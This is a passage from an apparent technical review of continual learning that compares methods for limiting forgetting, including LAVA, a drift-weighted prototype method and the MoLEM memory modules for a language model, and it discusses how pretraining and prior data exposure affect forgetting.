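LAVA reached 73.8 percent on DomainNet, with 0.6 points of forgetting, and 80.9 percent on ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes in 15 styles. KA-Prompt, which had the best average accuracy of the earlier methods compared, scored 67.1 percent on DomainNet and 75.1 percent on ImageNet-R.

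Language accounts for little of the improvement on DomainNet. With random vectors in place of the class names, LAVA still reached 73.0 percent, and without the matching loss it reached 73.6. Names mattered more on ImageNet-R, where LAVA reached 80.9 percent with them and 77.1 with random vectors, but encoding each class's number instead of its name still gave 79.3. Most of LAVA's advantage must therefore come from its other parts, such as the anchors and the way it combines features across domains.

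### Protecting the features that drift most

Kong and colleagues return to a single head. They freeze DINOv2, another pretrained image network, and train a small encoder $g$ on top of it. All domains share the encoder and one prototype per class. Because every new domain changes the encoder, the method has to detect which old classes are affected without keeping their images.

For each class in each domain, it stores two averages of DINOv2's features. One emphasises the image regions that DINOv2 attends to most, which usually contain the object. The other, $\nu$, emphasises the rest, which carries more of the background and style. A small network $q$ learns to predict the object's features from the background's. During training on a new domain, the method puts the stored background average of class $c$ from old domain $s$ through the current encoder and predictor, and measures

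$$\delta_{s,c}=1-\cos\left(q(g(\nu_{s,c})),\,a_c\right)$$

where $a_c$ is the class's prototype just before the new domain arrived. A value of 0 means the prediction still points in the same direction as the prototype. This drift is an indirect sign of forgetting, since it can also rise because the background has become a poorer guide to the class.

The method then adds a penalty for drift:

$$L_{\text{drift}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s,c}\omega_{s,c}\,\delta_{s,c},\qquad \omega_{s,c}\propto\delta_{s,c}^{\,\gamma}$$

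for $n$ stored pairs of class and domain. With $\gamma=2$, the value for DomainNet, a pair with a drift of 0.4 gets four times the weight of one with a drift of 0.2. Every old pair gets some protection, but most of it goes to those that have drifted furthest.

Drift also determines each domain's weight in a class's prototype. Domains with more drift get less weight, within limits. The newest domain has no drift by definition, so it gets the maximum weight. If five older domains have drifted equally, the newest supplies 74 percent of the prototype. Even so, giving all domains equal weight increased forgetting on DomainNet from 4.1 to 7.1 points.

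The complete method reached 61.8 percent accuracy on DomainNet, 87.8 on Office-Home and 79.4 on CDDB-Hard, with forgetting of 4.0, 0.2 and 6.7 points. Without the drift penalty, forgetting on DomainNet was 14.5 points. When the penalty kept its strength but protected all pairs equally, accuracy was 58.3 percent and forgetting 8.6 points, so concentrating the penalty on the pairs with the most drift improved both. With equal protection and a penalty one-third as strong, accuracy rose to 61.5 percent and forgetting to 9.9 points. The complete method forgot much less than this but was only slightly more accurate, so it had probably learned the earlier domains less well to begin with.

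These results don't show whether Kong and colleagues' single head is better or worse than LAVA's separate classifiers, because the pretrained networks and test procedures differ. Scores for the same method can vary widely between comparisons. SOYO, a method with separate parts for each domain, scores 51.2 percent on DomainNet in Kong and colleagues' comparison and 69.9 percent in Oh and colleagues', even though the same three researchers ran both comparisons.

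### Mathematics, science and code in one language model

A language model's output layer is also a single shared head. Its classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary (words and pieces of words), and it scores all of them each time the model generates one. Training on a new domain can therefore change the model's answers on any other subject.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, studied this with Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. It learned mathematics, science and code in turn, from 3,000 examples each, and the tests didn't state which subject a question came from. Their system, MoLEM, leaves all of Qwen's weights unchanged and adds four small memory modules per subject. Each module is a low-rank correction, like those in MILE, that produces a block of eight vectors, $M_k$. A small router picks two modules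 and combines their vectors:

$$M=\sum_k\alpha_k M_k$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. The system inserts the result after the question and up to five more times while the model writes its answer. The unchanged model then reads these vectors as if they were extra words.

A different mechanism chooses the subject. As in Muralidhara and colleagues' earlier street-scene system, each one has a small autoencoder, which here learns to rebuild the model's internal features $h$ at the end of the prompt. The system selects the subject $s$ with the smallest error,

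$$\hat s=\arg\min_s\left\|\mathrm{AE}_s(h)-h\right\|^2$$

and uses the original model alone if every autoencoder's error is above its threshold. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 test questions per subject, after training on all three.

| Method and order of training | Mathematics | Science | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.4 | 88.2 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning: mathematics, science, code | 12.8 | 27.2 | 63.2 | 34.4 |
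| Fine-tuning: code, science, mathematics | 54.8 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuning: science, code, mathematics | 54.8 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| One shared set of modules: mathematics, science, code | 25.8 | 59.8 | 69.8 | 51.8 |
| MoLEM, all three orders | 59.2 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |

In the main order, fine-tuning first raised the mathematics score to 57.2 percent, but the score later fell to 12.8, well below the original model's. Fine-tuning also damaged skills that came from pretraining. Training on mathematics alone lowered the code score from 72.0 to 32.8 percent. In the other two orders, the average ended 28 points higher, so testing a single order would mislead readers about how much forgetting fine-tuning causes.

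MoLEM lost no performance on earlier subjects because later training doesn't change the old modules, and the autoencoders never sent a test question to another subject's modules. Freezing the language model was not enough by itself, since the average fell to 51.8 percent with one shared set of modules.

MoLEM's gains were mostly in mathematics, where accuracy rose by 28.8 points, compared with 2.2 in code and 0.2 in science, which is one question out of 500. Part of the gain in mathematics may have come from learning to finish solutions within the 2,048-token limit on answers, rather than from better reasoning. Fine-tuning on code alone also raised the mathematics score, from 30.4 to 50.6 percent, which would fit this explanation.

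Fine-tuning is also a weak baseline here. When code came first, fine-tuning on it lowered the code score from 72.0 to 62.0 percent, before training on later domains could cause any forgetting. Part of the 39.5-point difference between MoLEM and fine-tuning in the main order may therefore come from training data or settings that didn't suit full fine-tuning.

### When similar prompts need different answers

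In a language model, a label conflict means that similar prompts should get different answers. Suppose two cities train an assistant on their own traffic rules, and a user asks, "How should I classify a minibus?" The right answer is "car" in city A and "bus" in city B. If the prompt is the same in both cities, training on city A's rules and then city B's will move the model towards "bus", as happens with an image that has two labels.

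Adding "in city B" to the prompt removes the conflict, because the model processes these words with the question from the first layer on. A user or an engineer can usually write such a cue into a prompt, but a picture of a minibus often has none.

Mathematics, science and code rarely conflict in this way, because a request for a program looks different from a physics question. The losses under fine-tuning therefore probably came from interference. The difference between domains also made routing easy in MoLEM's test. If people in two cities asked the same question in the same words, MoLEM's autoencoders would receive identical features, and the system would have no basis for choosing between the cities.

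### What pretraining changes

Pretraining often reduces forgetting. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found this on image and language benchmarks, and larger models and more diverse training text also helped. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting even under plain sequential fine-tuning when large pretrained models learned by reinforcement learning from their own current attempts. Forgetting returned without either the large pretrained model or this kind of reinforcement learning.

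But prolonged pretraining can make a language model forget more when it is later fine-tuned, according to earlier findings described in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026). A lower pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models pretrained with a different optimiser had a similar or slightly worse loss, but forgot less after fine-tuning to the same performance.

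One possible reason is that the model runs out of capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) had language models generate text and replayed it to them during fine-tuning. This almost eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity, but models that had trained almost to saturation could learn new material only by overwriting old material. Self-generated text can therefore sometimes replace a store of old data, but replay doesn't add capacity to a saturated model.

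### Domains the model has already seen

A pretrained model's training data may already include a domain that a benchmark treats as new. CLIP was trained on images and text from the web, which has plenty of clip art, paintings and sketches, and Qwen's training data certainly included mathematics and code. High accuracy on such a domain may reflect pretraining more than learning in sequence.

Earlier exposure can also make forgetting look milder. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some of the data from a later training stage into pretraining. The models then retained more of what they learned in that later stage when fine-tuned again. If a benchmark's data resemble the pretraining data, models may forget less of its domains for the same reason. That result would then not carry over to data unlike the pretraining data, such as a factory's sensor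 readings or images from a new kind of camera.

Oh and colleagues' results by domain are consistent with this. Adding trainable layers deep in the frozen network raised accuracy on QuickDraw's doodles by 5.7 points but made no difference on DomainNet's photographs. The network had already trained on ImageNet's photographs, so it presumably had little left to learn about photographs.

A simple precaution is to test the pretrained model on every domain before training, as Yu and colleagues did. *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026) does the same with CLIP to gauge its prior knowledge. The starting score separates existing ability from later gains, but it can't show whether the model has already seen the test items.

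Data that didn't exist at the time of pretraining make a stricter test. CDDB-Hard nearly meets this condition for networks pretrained on ImageNet, because its image generators are newer than ImageNet's photographs. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the frozen network scored 63.4 percent on CDDB-Hard, 30 points below joint training. The gap on Office-Home was 12 points.
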